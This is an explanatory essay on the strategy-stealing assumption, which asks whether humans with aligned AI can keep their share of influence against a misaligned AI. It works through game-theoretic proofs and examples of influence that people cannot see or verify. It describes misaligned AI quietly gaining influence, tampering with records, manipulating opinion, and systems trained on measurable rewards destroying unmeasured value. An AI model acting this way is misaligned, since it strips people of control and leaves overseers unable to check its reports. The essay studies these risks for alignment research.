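# The strategy-stealing assumption when AI influence is hidden from humans

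## What the strategy-stealing assumption claims

The strategy-stealing assumption is a claim about how people and artificial intelligence (AI) systems would compete for influence over the long-run future. It comes from AI alignment, the study of how to build AI systems that try to do what their users want. Paul Christiano (2019) put it forward in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, using a simple case. Christiano ran the language model alignment team at OpenAI and later worked at the Alignment Research Center (Daniel Filan, 2021).

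In one hypothetical case, a misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues long-term goals its users do not share, controls 1% of the world's resources. People control the other 99% and have help from aligned AI, which tries to do what its users want, including keeping them informed and in control. One might hope that, on average, at least 99% of the universe's resources would then end up being used in ways people like.

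The argument for that hope starts by dividing the people into 99 groups with 1% of the resources each, leaving 1% for the misaligned AI. If every group gains influence as effectively as the AI does, then by symmetry each of the 100 parties can expect 1% of the total influence, and the human groups together can expect 99%. This holds even if one party ends up with everything, because there is a 99% chance that the winner is a human group. People's expected share is still 99%, although they have a 1% chance of losing it all. Christiano credits the argument to Jessica Taylor, who had proved theorems of this kind for games in which the players' payoffs sum to one.

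All the weight rests on the words "as effectively". The strategy-stealing assumption is the premise that fills them in:

*For any strategy a misaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that wins similar flexible influence.*

"Flexible" influence consists of resources and positions whose use people can decide later. Money, land and computing hardware are flexible, but a factory that can only make paperclips or a constitution that fixes one ideology forever is not. The assumption is limited to flexible influence because people do not yet know what they want in the long run, whereas a misaligned AI may know exactly what it wants. An aligned AI can therefore get its users into a strong position without first working out what a good future looks like, and ask them later.

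Flexibility also limits which plans people would have to match. An AI that wants paperclips may spend its resources on making them, which is a plan people have no use for and little to fear from. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing*, an explanatory essay, points out that if people have let 10% of all power slip to such an AI and it turns that 10% into paperclips, they lose only that 10%. The dangerous plans turn a small share of influence into a larger one, and these are the plans most likely to be useful to someone with different goals.

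The assumption is about how much influence people keep, not how well things turn out. People could keep 99% of all influence and then waste it. In the comments under Christiano's post, Wei Dai complained that people switch between this narrow claim and a stronger one, that keeping the influence would also lead to an acceptable future. Only the narrow claim is at issue here.

The 1%/99% case starts from a fairly fortunate position. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who summarised the post for a newsletter, thought that people who had solved alignment, held 99% of resources and weren't fighting each other would probably keep at least 99%. But he usually worried about scenarios in which nobody solves alignment, developers deploy misaligned AI anyway, and that AI ends up with most of the resources. He thought the 1%/99% case could arise if developers had mostly solved alignment but still built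 some misaligned systems by accident, or if malicious people built them on purpose.

### Where the name comes from

"Strategy stealing" is an old term from the mathematics of two-player games. In the board game Hex, players take turns placing stones on a diamond-shaped board of hexagonal cells, and each tries to connect their own two opposite sides with an unbroken chain. Suppose the second player had a strategy that always won. The first player could then place a stone anywhere, ignore it, and follow that strategy as if they had moved second. If the strategy requires the cell that the ignored stone already occupies, they place a stone on any free cell and ignore that one instead. An extra stone of your own never hurts you in Hex, so the first player would also win. Both players cannot win the same game, so the second player has no such strategy. Since Hex cannot end in a draw, the first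 player must have one.

The "stolen" strategy in this proof turns out not to exist, and the first player doesn't learn it by watching the second player. The proof shows that the first player has a winning strategy, but not how to find it, which is very hard on a large board.

The appeal to symmetry carries over to AI, but little else in the Hex argument does. If two parties start from equivalent positions and one of them has a good option, the other should have one too. Hex has two players who take turns, have mirror-image goals and see the whole board. In Christiano's case, many parties act at once, they end up with shares instead of a win or a loss, their goals differ in kind, and much of the situation may be hidden from them. The Hex proof also derives a contradiction from the fact that both players can't win, whereas a hundred parties can all do equally well. For AI, strategy-stealing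 is therefore an assumption that depends on how closely the symmetry holds.

### Why it might hold by default

Christiano admits that he has no clean argument for the assumption, but it seems to him a natural starting point given his rough picture of what the long-run future depends on.

On his account, the outcome depends on which outcomes are physically possible and how much influence each set of preferences has. He thinks present decisions barely affect the range of possible outcomes, because that depends mostly on facts about distant stars. Colonising space sooner would secure more resources, but decisions today shift the timetable only by decades, while astronomical events take millions of millennia. He also expects groups with different preferences to eventually settle on efficient outcomes, since otherwise there would be a change they all preferred. So, apart from causing extinction,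 present decisions mainly affect the outcome by changing the relative influence of different preferences.

Wei Dai objected to the step about efficiency because coordination might stay hard even in the long run, and Christiano himself had flagged bargaining failures as a reason for doubt. If the parties destroy much of what they are fighting over, people can match every move the misaligned AI makes and still end up with 99% of something much smaller.

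On this picture, preferences carry weight today largely because someone who holds them controls resources. Strategies for gaining resources look easy to copy. An aligned AI can make money exactly as a misaligned AI would, but send it to a different bank account, and Christiano thinks the same is true of most ways of gathering resources.

Some methods work by favouring people who share one's values, for example by choosing to collaborate with them. A group can copy such a method only if its own values are at least as common as those of the group it is copying, so a majority can copy a minority's method but not the reverse. This helps people in the 1%/99% case, where they are the majority.

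Other methods involve no flexible influence at all. Christiano imagines a parliament with obscure rules, in which some manoeuvre benefits one set of values and nobody can use it to benefit another. The best defence he can suggest is for the group as a whole to keep the option of setting up a different parliament that favours no particular values, and he is not sure that even this would be enough. Matching a plan for making money is easy because money is equally useful for any goal, and the less this is true of a source of influence, the weaker the case for the default becomes.

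### How close to true

Christiano concluded that the strategy-stealing assumption "isn't really true", but is a good enough approximation for people to act as if it were true and then study its failures one by one. He warned that anyone who found enough failures might eventually stop treating it as a default.

He wanted the assumption because it would give alignment researchers an easier goal. If it roughly holds, they only need to build an AI that keeps its users competitive until those users have worked out what is good for humanity in the long run. The AI does not have to know this itself. This easier goal is an important part of why he thinks researchers can solve alignment. He also notes that a large majority can simply stop a minority from doing something harmful, instead of matching its strategy.

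Zvi Mowshowitz came to the opposite view of the same post in *Zvi's 2019 Reviews*, written for a retrospective in which users of the forum LessWrong reassessed the posts of 2019. He praised the post as even-handed but thought it made a persuasive case that the assumption is mostly false, and he found it odd that Christiano ended by treating it as mostly true. He thought the misaligned side would have enough strategic and tactical advantages to gain influence out of proportion to its resources, even in close to ideal conditions. After watching how people behaved in 2020, he was also highly sceptical that conditions would be anywhere near ideal.

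*Credence polls for 26 claims from the 2019 review* asked readers how likely it is that the strategy-stealing assumption is a good enough approximation to act on. Of the 23 people whose answers appear under Christiano's post, 18 gave less than 50%, with a median of 28%. Mowshowitz gave 17%, and the highest answer was 75%. The respondents chose to take part, and the poll came with a warning not to treat the answers as careful forecasts. Still, the answers are a reason not to cite the assumption as an established result.

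Christiano and Mowshowitz both think the assumption fails in places, but they disagree more about how large the failures are than about the facts. Christiano tends to judge the individual failures as bounded. For example, if a misaligned AI puts all its resources into influencing the future while people put in only a tenth of theirs, the AI might end up with something like 10% of the influence instead of 1%. He regards this as a one-time advantage that doesn't change the basic dynamics and that a majority could perhaps reverse, for instance by taxing savers. People would still keep about 90% of the influence. Whether that counts as "good enough" depends on whether other failures add to this one and whether any of them keeps growing. Christiano gives mostly qualitative guesses on this, and Mowshowitz gives no numbers beyond his answer to the poll, so neither verdict can replace an estimate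 of how large a particular failure would be.

### Copying a plan and searching for one

"Stealing" a strategy can mean copying a plan one has seen someone else carry out, or searching for plans as well as the other side does without seeing what it has found. Only the second is possible when the other side keeps its plans secret.

*A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* illustrates copying with a hedge fund. The owner of a million dollars accidentally gives $100,000 to a rival, splits the remaining $900,000 into nine funds, and has each of them do what the rival does. This works only if the owner knows what the rival is doing, which firms use information security to hide from competitors. The owner must also be able to carry out the same strategy. Learning that the rival has trained a machine learning model on historical prices wouldn't help a fund without competent engineers, although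 having the rival's code and data would.

The same essay then describes something closer to searching for a strategy. A very competent fund may need no plan beyond "do the best thing to make money". It can keep up with the rival without knowing anything about the rival's trades, because it is equally good at finding its own. If the misaligned AI's plan would be useless to people, such as a plan to kill everyone, they may still be able to use the way of thinking that produced it to pursue something they want.

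Christiano has in mind an aligned AI that searches for a strategy itself. Wei Dai raised the problem of secrecy in the comments. He said a misaligned AI might come up with a long-term plan that the aligned AI cannot observe or understand, for example because the aligned AI serves its users' short-term preferences and the users can't understand the plan either. Christiano answered that he pictured the aligned AI using whatever procedure the misaligned AI had used to find the plan, rather than observing and copying it. Dai suggested that "strategy matching" would be a better name, which is a fair point, though Christiano's usage is faithful to the game theory, where stealing a strategy doesn't involve watching the other player either.

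Dai followed up with a harder question about what the aligned AI would search for. The misaligned AI searches for whatever serves its own fixed goal, but the aligned AI has no such goal, so it cannot run exactly the same search. Christiano replied that even an aligned AI that understood nothing about its users could look for plans that are useful for a wide variety of long-term goals. In the same discussion, he phrased this from the user's perspective as "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want".

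It is hard to tell whether an AI has followed that instruction. If the misaligned AI's plan is secret, the 99% cannot copy it and depends entirely on how well the aligned AI searches for a plan of its own. To search equally well, the aligned AI may have to prefer one plan over another because of facts that its users cannot check. People who train an AI by rewarding what they can check may never get it to use those facts on their behalf.

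This difficulty falls under AI alignment, the first of the eleven ways Christiano lists that the assumption could fail, and the one he considers most important. The other ten are values drifting over generations, institutions with their own agendas, the physical fragility of humans, their openness to manipulation, ideas that persuade more easily than others, bargaining by threat, recklessness, AIs coordinating better than people do, odd effects of simulated worlds, and human preferences about things other than the long run. Several of these could be serious, but even if none of them applied, readers would still need to judge whether the 99% figure holds when part of the misaligned AI's influence is hidden, meaning that the growth of that influence depends on facts people cannot see, verify or reward.

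## When a majority can guarantee its share

The 99% figure rests on a theorem by Jessica Taylor, under which a large coalition can get a share proportional to its size, whatever the facts of the world turn out to be, as long as it can copy what the other players are doing. The proof is short, and it shows what a majority loses when it can't see the minority's plan or when the minority knows something the majority doesn't.

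### The game

The game has n players, who each choose an action from the same set. Each player's share of the total depends on all n actions and on X, an unknown fact about the world that no player controls. No share is negative and the shares always sum to one, so Taylor called this a unit-sum game. In Christiano's case, the total is all long-run influence and n is 100.

Taylor had already used an unknown of this kind in *Pursuing convergent instrumental subgoals on the user’s behalf*, which asks whether the sun will turn green or blue in ten years. People can't settle their disagreement about this because they have different priors, meaning the probabilities they assign before seeing any evidence. Those who expect a green sun buy solar panels that absorb green light, and those who expect a blue sun buy panels that absorb blue light. An AI that invests for someone with no view can match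 the market. If 60% of everyone's panels absorb green light, it spends 60% of its user's panel budget on green and 40% on blue. The user then generates the same fraction of the world's energy under either sun, without having forecast its color. This works only if the AI can estimate how everyone else is betting, and the theorem has the same condition.

Taylor also assumes that the game is symmetric. If two players swap actions, they swap shares, and nobody else's share changes. What a player gets depends on what everyone does and not on who they are. (The formula Taylor printed for this contains a slip, because it rearranges the actions in the wrong direction. Ham (2013), in *Notions of Symmetry for Finite Strategic-Form Games*, found the same slip in a 1986 economics paper and proved that with three or more players it forces all payoffs to be equal. Everyone in a unit-sum game would then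 always get 1/n, and there would be nothing left to prove. Taylor's argument works with the ordinary meaning of symmetry, so the slip does no harm.)

Finally, the players form coalitions, with each player in exactly one. A coalition's policy is a probability distribution over the combined actions of its members, so members can coordinate their random choices, but different coalitions randomize independently. A policy cannot depend on X, so players must decide whether to buy solar panels before they know how sunny it will be.

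### The theorem and its proof

Taylor first showed that a minority has no guaranteed share. Suppose everyone names a number from 1 to k, and the players who named the most popular number split the total. A majority coalition can pick a number at random and have all its members name it. Anyone outside the coalition has a 1/k chance of naming the same number, so with a large enough k the majority gets almost everything. A misaligned AI with 1% of the resources therefore has no general guarantee of 1% of the influence.

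A majority does have a guarantee, which is Taylor's second theorem:

*If a coalition has at least (k − 1)/k of the players, for some whole number k above 1, then for any policies the other coalitions use, it has a policy that gets it at least (k − 1)/k of the expected shares, whatever X is.*

The proof treats everyone outside the majority coalition as one minority. The minority has at most 1/k of the players, so the majority can divide itself into k − 1 groups of the same size as the minority. Each group then uses the minority's policy, randomizing independently, and any players left over can do anything.

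There are now k groups of equal size, all using the same policy. If one of the majority's groups traded places with the minority, every combination of actions would be as likely as before, and by symmetry the two groups would trade shares, so they must have the same expected share. This is true for every group and every value of X. Since k equal shares can't add up to more than one, the minority expects at most 1/k, and the majority gets the rest.

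With 99 players out of 100, k is 100 and each group is a single player. All 99 do what the outsider does, so each player expects 1% and the majority expects 99% in total. The majority doesn't need to know what X is or how the outsider's coin will land. It only needs to know the odds the outsider is using.

The theorem guarantees only a proportional share, and only in expectation. Taylor agreed with this when a commenter suggested that the theorem might prove less than it seemed to.

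### Why 66% can turn into 50%

The players left over in the proof can reduce the majority's share. Stuart Armstrong showed this with a colour game that a commenter suggested. In a version where the shares sum to one, five people each pick red or blue, and those who picked the less popular colour split everything equally.

Two of the five form a pair, and one picks red while the other picks blue. If the remaining three all pick blue, the pair's red player takes everything. If two of them pick blue and one picks red, red is the less popular colour, with one player from each side, and each side gets half. So the three can't get more than 50%, although they are 60% of the players. This is true even if they see the pair's picks before choosing. Two of the three can copy the pair, but the third then makes whichever colour they pick the more popular one and gets nothing.

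The game also works with more colours. Suppose there are 34 colours and 100 players, and a team of 34 puts one player on each colour. The least popular colour can't have more than two players on it, since three on every colour would take 102 players. One of those two belongs to the team, so the team gets at least half and the other 66 players get at most half. With more players, a coalition can be arbitrarily close to two thirds of the total and still get at most 50%.

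Taylor's theorem guarantees such a coalition exactly 50%, because it falls just short of the two thirds that k = 3 would require. Armstrong's game therefore shows that nobody can improve the bound in general. The loss from rounding is tiny when the minority is small. If 97 players face 3, the majority forms 32 groups of three with one player left over, and its guarantee is 32/33, or 96.97%. If 99 players face one, nobody is left over, so rounding causes no loss.

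### What the proof relies on

**Symmetric payoffs.** People with 1% of the world's resources must get the same result as a misaligned AI with 1% if they do the same thing. This assumption could fail if, for example, the law lets only one of them own land. For a single outsider, a weaker symmetry would be enough. Ham describes three players sitting in a circle who don't mind if everyone moves one seat along, but do mind if their two neighbours swap. If all three use the same policy independently, each still expects an equal share. Larger minorities need the full assumption because the proof has to swap whole groups.

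In the theorem, the majority knows the minority's policy before it picks a reply. That reply works for every X, but the majority may need a different reply to each policy.

**Actions that mean the same for everyone.** Taylor saw defining such actions as a major problem, because what someone should do to gain resources depends on their situation, such as where they are. If a company in Rotterdam gets rich by buying the warehouse next door, a company in Nairobi gains nothing from buying that warehouse, and perhaps nothing from buying the one next to its own office. Taylor suggested treating an action as a way of turning one's circumstances into a plan for gathering resources. But it isn't obvious how to interpret another agent's behaviour in those terms so that someone else could copy it, and Taylor left the question open.

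A commenter on *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn’t work even for consequentialists* objected that real competition over the long-run future has no fixed total. Settling space may be more like overusing a common pasture, and a large war could shrink the total. The copying argument partly survives this objection, because symmetry still gives equal groups equal expected amounts if the total varies. But people may not be willing to copy a threat of mutual destruction.

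Taylor also wrote that it seems easier for a small coalition to spy on a large one than the reverse, because a large coalition has more members who can leak. A majority therefore can't rely on a secret coin toss shared by all its members, which it needs in the game of naming the most popular number. Taylor pointed out that the copying proof doesn't require such a toss, because the members of each group within the majority share a coin only with each other, as the members of the minority do.

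I think this answers only half of the worry.

It deals with leaks from the majority, but the majority also has to learn the minority's policy, which a small coalition that is hard to spy on can keep secret.

### When the majority can't see the policy

Suppose 100 investors have equal budgets for solar panels, which come in green and blue. The sun will turn one of those colours, and the owners of matching panels will share all the energy in proportion to how many they own. One investor buys only green panels. The other 99 can't see this, so they split their money evenly between the colours. If the sun turns blue, the 99 get all the energy. If it turns green, they own 49.5 of the 50.5 budgets' worth of green panels and get 98.0% of the energy.

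Under a green sun they end up with slightly less than 99%. No other split would guarantee them 99% under both suns, because being sure of it under either colour would require putting all their money into panels of that colour. So when the policy is hidden, the guarantee no longer holds for every X. If the two colours are equally likely, though, the 99 still expect 99.01% on average.

The minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928, shows that this holds generally, provided that both sides agree on the probabilities for X and neither knows more about it than the other. The argument has three steps:

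1. Replace each share with its average over X. As Cuff (2009), in *State Information in Bayesian Games*, explains, when neither player knows the state of the world, the average payoffs are enough to work out the value of the game.
2. Treat each coalition as a single player. *Correlated vs. Uncorrelated Randomness in Adversarial Congestion Team Games* (2023) makes the same move for teams whose members can coordinate their random choices. Since the total is fixed, whatever one side gains the other loses.
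3. Apply the minimax theorem. In a finite game of this kind, a player who must commit to a policy first can secure as much, on average, as one who sees the opponent's policy and then replies. Taylor's theorem gives a majority that replies second at least (k − 1)/k, so a majority that can't see the policy can secure the same expected share.

Treating the 99 players as one doesn't require a shared secret coin here, because the game is symmetric. John Nash proved in 1951 that every finite symmetric game has an equilibrium in which all the players use the same policy, each tossing their own coin. If all 100 players used it, each would expect 1%, and none would gain by switching. An outsider facing 99 players who use that policy therefore can't expect more than 1%. In general, a team that can't coordinate may have to accept less than one that can, and *Algorithms and Complexity for Computing Nash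 Equilibria in Adversarial Team Games* (2023) studies the best that a team without coordination can guarantee.

Because the majority can't see the policy, it now depends on its own probabilities for X. If it wrongly thinks a green sun is almost impossible, it will own few green panels when it needs them. Taylor's market-matching trick was attractive because it avoided this dependence. If the misaligned AI's probabilities are better than people's, the two sides are not equally ignorant, and the minimax argument no longer applies.

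### When the minority knows more

In games where one side's gain is the other's loss, extra information can't hurt the player who has it. *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games and a Partial Converse* (2020) derives this result for a broad class of such games. Extra information for the minority therefore can't help the majority, and how much it hurts the majority depends on the game.

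This example was invented for this report. X is one of m equally likely colours, and each of 100 players names a colour. Those who name X split everything equally, and if nobody does, all 100 split it. One player, the outsider, knows X and always names it. The other 99 don't know X, so their best strategy is to spread their guesses as evenly as they can, because each extra guesser on a colour adds less to their combined share than the one before.

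With 3 colours, 33 of the majority's 99 members are right and share with the outsider, so the majority gets 33/34, or 97%. With 99 colours, exactly one member is right and gets half. With 990 colours, the 99 members can cover only a tenth of the colours, so they have a 10% chance of getting half, and their expected share is 5%.

| Number of colours | Majority's expected share if the outsider guesses blindly | Majority's expected share if the outsider knows X |
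|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99.0% | 97.1% |
| 11 | 99.1% | 90.0% |
| 99 | 99.5% | 50.0% |
| 990 | 99.0% | 5.0% |

The middle column shows that a hidden policy does little harm by itself. With 11 colours, an informed outsider takes 10% every time. A blind outsider takes 10% only when it happens to be right, which is one time in eleven, and the 99 take everything the rest of the time.

The 99 may understand the outsider's policy, "name the right colour", but they can't use it without knowing X. Taylor's theorem doesn't cover a policy like this, because policies in that game can't depend on X. Adding "name the right colour" to the list of actions wouldn't make the theorem apply, because only one player could carry it out, so the players would no longer all have the same options.

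The example is harsh on the majority in one respect, because all influence depends on X. If only a tenth did and the players split the rest evenly, the majority would still keep about 90% in the case with 990 colours. The example also covers a single division of influence and leaves out any growth in shares over time. It does show that 99% of the players can end up with almost any share, depending on how hard the minority's secret is to guess and how much influence depends on it.

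The majority could get its 99% back by seeing which colour the outsider names before choosing, or by learning X some other way. Christiano replies that nobody needs to observe the misaligned AI's plan. This amounts to the second option, because an aligned AI would work out X for itself.

An adviser who knows X may not be enough, though, if the adviser can pass on only part of it. Cuff analysed a game with a hidden state that has two equally likely values. Player A can either name the state, and suffer ruinous losses if wrong, or play safe. If both players play optimally, A's expected payoff is 1/2 if neither knows the state, 3/4 if both do, 3/2 if only A does, and 0 if only B does.

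Cuff then supposed that B sees the state over many rounds, while A hears about it only from a helper who can send a limited amount of information. A standard compression method could give A the right mix of moves using a quarter of a bit per round. But B could predict every one of those moves, and A would get 0, as if there were no helper. To get A back to 3/4, the helper has to send about 0.81 bits per round, compared with one bit for telling A the state.

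## Sorting influence by whether people can see, verify and reward it

In the colour-guessing game, 99 players could lose most of their share to a single outsider who knew the winning colour. How vulnerable people are to a similar loss depends on how much real influence rests on facts that an AI can work out but people can't access. Christiano (2020) proposed a definition of such facts in *Inaccessible Information*.

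### Accessible and inaccessible information

Suppose someone trains a model to predict what Alice will say next. They can compare each prediction with what she says and correct the model's errors. To predict her well, the model may build a detailed picture of her thoughts, but nobody can compare that picture with the thoughts themselves. The trainers can only access the picture indirectly, for instance by asking what Alice would say in different circumstances. Christiano calls what Alice will say accessible and what she is thinking inaccessible.

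Information can become accessible in two ways:

- **Direct checking.** People can check the fact themselves, perhaps with the help of other accessible facts. Experiments can tell them roughly what Alice would do in a given situation, but not in a situation they have no way to create. Some facts are easier to check than others, and Christiano draws the line at whether people can test something even once during training.
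- **Transfer.** A model trained on facts people can check may also get other facts right. If the simplest way to predict the next day is an accurate physical simulation, the same simulation may work for the next year. Christiano finds this "kind of dicey" and doesn't know whether long-term predictions count as accessible. He thinks transfer is unlikely for Alice's thoughts, because the model would need extra machinery to turn its internal picture into a description, and predicting her words doesn't require that machinery.

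Information is accessible if it can be reached by direct checking or transfer, including in several steps that each build on facts already reached. All other information is inaccessible.

Christiano's other examples also pair an accessible fact with an inaccessible one. People can check how senators vote, but perhaps not the state of the alliances behind the votes; whether a machine breaks tomorrow, but not whether a component has hard-to-observe damage; and whether an argument convinces them, but not always whether it is correct. The inaccessible fact often helps predict the accessible one, so training a model on things people can check may lead it to infer things they can't.

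One commenter objected to the second method because the simplest model that gets the checkable facts right might answer every other question with whatever would please its trainers. The commenter asked why those answers should count as accessible. Christiano replied that they count only if they are correct. For example, a model's answer that Neptune weighs 100 kg doesn't make Neptune's weight accessible. The commenter accepted this but didn't think it helped much, because people who can't tell a correct transfer from an incorrect one have no reason to trust either.

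The commenter seems right. Under Christiano's definition, whether a fact is accessible can depend on whether the model's answer is true, which may be what people are trying to find out. So a fact can be accessible even when no one is entitled to rely on it. Someone choosing between two plans needs to know which answers to rely on, and can't work that out from the definition alone.

### Three questions about any form of influence

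For practical purposes, it helps to replace the single line between accessible and inaccessible with three questions:

1. Can people see the influence growing?
2. Can they verify a claim about how much it is worth?
3. Can they reward an AI for building it?

Each question concerns a different part of the strategy-stealing argument. Whether people can see influence matters mostly when it is a misaligned AI's, because they can't copy or resist what they don't notice. Failing to see it need not do them much harm, since a majority that can't see its opponent's policy can still expect its proportional share when both sides know equally little about the world. Whether people can verify influence matters for their own choices. If they can't tell what a position is worth and the misaligned AI can, they are like the 99 players who didn't know the winning colour.

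Rewarding is harder than verifying. With a month of work, an expert might be able to determine what a patent is worth, but developers may need thousands of judgements to train an AI, and they need them soon after it acts. A fact can therefore pass Christiano's test of being checkable once and still be useless for training. Developers can also reward a measurable stand-in for something they can't verify, but this can be worse than giving no reward.

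The table applies the questions to eight forms of influence. Nobody has measured these things systematically, so the answers are rough judgements.

| Form of influence | Can people see it growing? | Can they verify its value? | Can they reward an AI for building it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank balances | Their own, yes; other people's, often not | Mostly, if the records are honest | Yes |
| Computing power | Large data centres, yes; scattered or stolen capacity, less so | Mostly, by running test jobs | Yes |
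| Customer goodwill | Partly, through surveys and repeat sales | Only roughly, and over years | Only through stand-ins such as ratings |
| Maintainable code | Yes, if they read it | Partly, through expert review | Cheaply for passing tests; at some cost for quality |
| Reputation with allies | Public statements, yes; private opinions, no | Often only when they need the ally's help | Hardly |
| Strategic position, such as control of a key supplier | The holding, yes; its importance, often not | Often only in a crisis | Hardly |
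| Human opinion | Changes, yes; their causes, often not | What people say, yes; what they would think on reflection, no | Easily for what people say, which also rewards manipulation |
| Influence over how later AI systems are trained | Changes to data and code, if someone logs them | Poorly, because effects may appear only in untested situations | Mostly through the new system's test scores |

The default argument for strategy-stealing works best in the first two rows, where people can usually check what their AI has gained for them. Christiano has doubts even here, because people can directly check the bank statement, but they care about who really controls the account and what would happen if they tried to spend the money. If a misaligned AI can tamper with the records, the influence in the first row becomes harder to check, like that in the later rows.

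Goodwill and reputation are also useful for almost any goal, so they count as flexible influence. But people may not know how much they have. An AI could use up a company's reputation to raise this year's profit, and the accounts would show only the profit.

People may fail to recognise the value of a strategic position even when none of the facts are hidden. They may know exactly who owns a small chemical plant without realising that a whole industry will depend on it in five years. In the comments under his post, Christiano treated this as part of the alignment problem. He argued that if misaligned AIs realise that a resource is valuable, and aligned AIs either don't realise it or can't connect it with what their users want, developers have failed to build a competitive aligned AI.

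Influence over human opinion is unusual because it is easier to reward than to verify. A developer can ask people whether they agree with an AI and reward the AI when they do. But this also rewards arguments that are convincing but wrong, so an AI trained this way may gain influence over its users while its scores improve.

The last row may matter most over long periods, because whoever influences how later systems are trained may also influence what those systems do to their successors. A developer can record every change to the training data and still not know how each change will affect the next system's behaviour in untested situations.

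These answers can change. Accounting made some forms of wealth much easier to verify, and better tools for reading code or auditing AI systems could do the same for other kinds of influence. An AI that gains from being hard to audit could also make influence harder to see, verify or reward.

### When only the measurable part earns a reward

Christiano imagines a company that makes every decision by A/B testing, which means giving two versions of something to different groups of customers and keeping the version that scores better on some metric. He expects that such a company would use up every resource it couldn't measure. Its code would become impossible to maintain, customers would lose patience, its research would stall, it would struggle to hire people, and it would get into trouble with regulators.

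The A/B-testing company is a thought experiment, not evidence about real companies, whose managers also use their judgement. Christiano worries that this judgement will stop being enough. If running a business with highly capable AI depends on facts that people can't check, people who stick to checkable metrics might lose to AIs that also use those facts, much as the A/B-testing company would lose to a normal one.

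An actor can often make a visible gain by accepting a hidden loss. Christiano's examples of such losses include leaking critical information, alienating an important ally and going into debt. Competitors can also exploit this by offering deals whose real drawbacks they have hidden.

Suppose an AI that manages sales is choosing between two plans. Plan P pressures customers into bad contracts, for a visible gain of 10, but destroys goodwill worth 6. Plan Q treats customers well, for a visible gain of 7, and builds goodwill worth 5. P is worth 4 in total and Q is worth 12, but if the company rewards only visible results, the AI will learn to choose P.

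Suppose a misaligned AI runs a competing business and can estimate both parts. It chooses Q and gains three times as much as the company that chose P. But anyone who compared their accounts would think the company was winning, 10 to 7.

The company can avoid this mistake without perfect information. Suppose its reviewers can detect a fraction *w* of the hidden gains and losses. They would score P at 10 − 6*w* and Q at 7 + 5*w*, so Q comes out ahead once *w* is above 3/11, or about 27%. This threshold is low because the plans differ so much. If Q's hidden gain were only 1, its total would still be twice P's, but the reviewers would have to detect about 43% of the hidden gains and losses.

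Ignoring hidden effects would do less damage if visible and hidden gains were unrelated across plans. Choosing the plan with the highest visible gain would then give an average hidden gain, so people would miss some opportunities but wouldn't systematically destroy anything. The damage comes from plans that get their visible gains by causing hidden losses, and a strong search for visible gains will tend to find such plans wherever they exist.

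#### Holmström and Milgrom's result

Economists have analysed a version of this problem in human workers. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) asked how an employer should pay someone who has several tasks when the employer can measure only some of them. One of their examples is the debate about paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills that standardised tests measure and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication skills.

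Their clearest result is about a homeowner who hires a contractor. The homeowner can measure whether the contractor finishes on time, but not courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice. The contractor can move effort freely between speed and care, and is willing to do a certain amount of work for a fixed wage. The model also assumes that a job done with no care at all is worth nothing to the homeowner. Under these assumptions, the best bonus for speed is zero:

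1. If there is no bonus, the contractor doesn't mind how to divide the effort and will follow the homeowner's wishes. The homeowner can ask for the best mix of speed and care.
2. If there is any bonus for speed, however small, effort spent on speed earns money and effort spent on care earns none. Both are equally tiring, so the contractor puts everything into speed and the job is worthless.
3. If there is a penalty for speed, the contractor stops trying to finish on time and also does less work in total, so the homeowner is worse off than with a fixed wage.

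The bonus has such a drastic effect because the contractor can swap one kind of effort for the other without limit. Holmstrom and Milgrom also give a formula for less extreme cases. If the worker doesn't mind financial risk, or if the employer can measure the first task perfectly, it simplifies to:

*best bonus = B₁ − B₂ × d*

B₁ is the value of a little more work on the measured task, and B₂ is the same for the unmeasured task. d is the amount of unmeasured work that the worker drops for each extra unit of measured work. If B₁ is 10, B₂ is 8 and d is one half, the best bonus is 6. If d is one and a half, the best bonus is −2, so the employer should discourage the measured task even though it is valuable. If the two tasks help each other, d is negative and the best bonus is more than 10.

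So whether it's a mistake to reward what one can measure depends on whether the measured work crowds out the rest. An AI with plenty of computing power may not have to choose between tasks the way a tired contractor does. But measured and unmeasured work can conflict even when effort isn't scarce. Plan P destroys goodwill because of how it makes its sales, and more computing power wouldn't change that.

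The theorem doesn't apply directly to AI training. A contractor wants money, whereas training changes a model's behaviour and need not give it reward as a goal. The pressure is similar, though, because training strengthens whatever behaviour scores better, so it will tend to weaken behaviour that protects an unmeasured asset but lowers the score. The homeowner can also count on the contractor to follow instructions when there is no bonus. AI developers would have to get that willingness from alignment, and training only on measurable results may not produce it.

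#### Why the owner has an advantage

Holmstrom and Milgrom then looked at workers who produce output and also look after an asset whose value is hard to measure. If the employer owns the asset and needs the worker to do both, the best contract pays a fixed wage. If the worker owns the asset, the employer can safely offer strong incentives for output, because the worker bears any loss in the asset's value. The fast-food industry fits this pattern. Franchisees of chains such as McDonald's and Burger King kept at least 90% of their sales after royalties, while managers of company-owned stores typically had no explicit incentive pay. This doesn't prove the theory, since franchisees and managers may differ in other ways too.

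A misaligned AI that gathers influence for itself is like the franchisee. It keeps the goodwill and strategic positions it builds, so it has a reason to build them even if nobody else can measure them. It still has to estimate their value, but it doesn't have to prove the estimate to anyone.

People can't solve their side of the problem by giving ownership to their own AI, because they would be giving away the influence they want to keep. The equivalent of the fixed wage in AI training would be to push less hard on measurable results, which would put people at a disadvantage against a misaligned AI that is competing for the same resources and doesn't need to hold back.

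Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest giving the easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong incentives, and the others to a second worker, with weaker ones. Similarly, developers could train one AI hard on trading profits and leave relations with allies to people or to a more cautiously trained system. This works only if the tasks are separate. A salesperson who misleads customers loses their goodwill during the sale, and a colleague in another department can't easily win it back.

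### How large the gap is in software

Software is convenient for measuring the difference between visible and full results, because automatic tests are easy to run and experienced programmers can judge most of what the tests miss. METR, a research organisation that evaluates the abilities of AI systems, made this comparison in its *Research Update* (2025).

METR took 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. Human maintainers had needed between 20 minutes and four hours for each task, averaging 1.3 hours. An AI agent running on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted the same tasks, and METR ran its code against tests that the human programmers had written. The agent couldn't see these tests, which made it hard to write code that would pass them without solving the task. METR also excluded runs in which the agent had found the human solution online.

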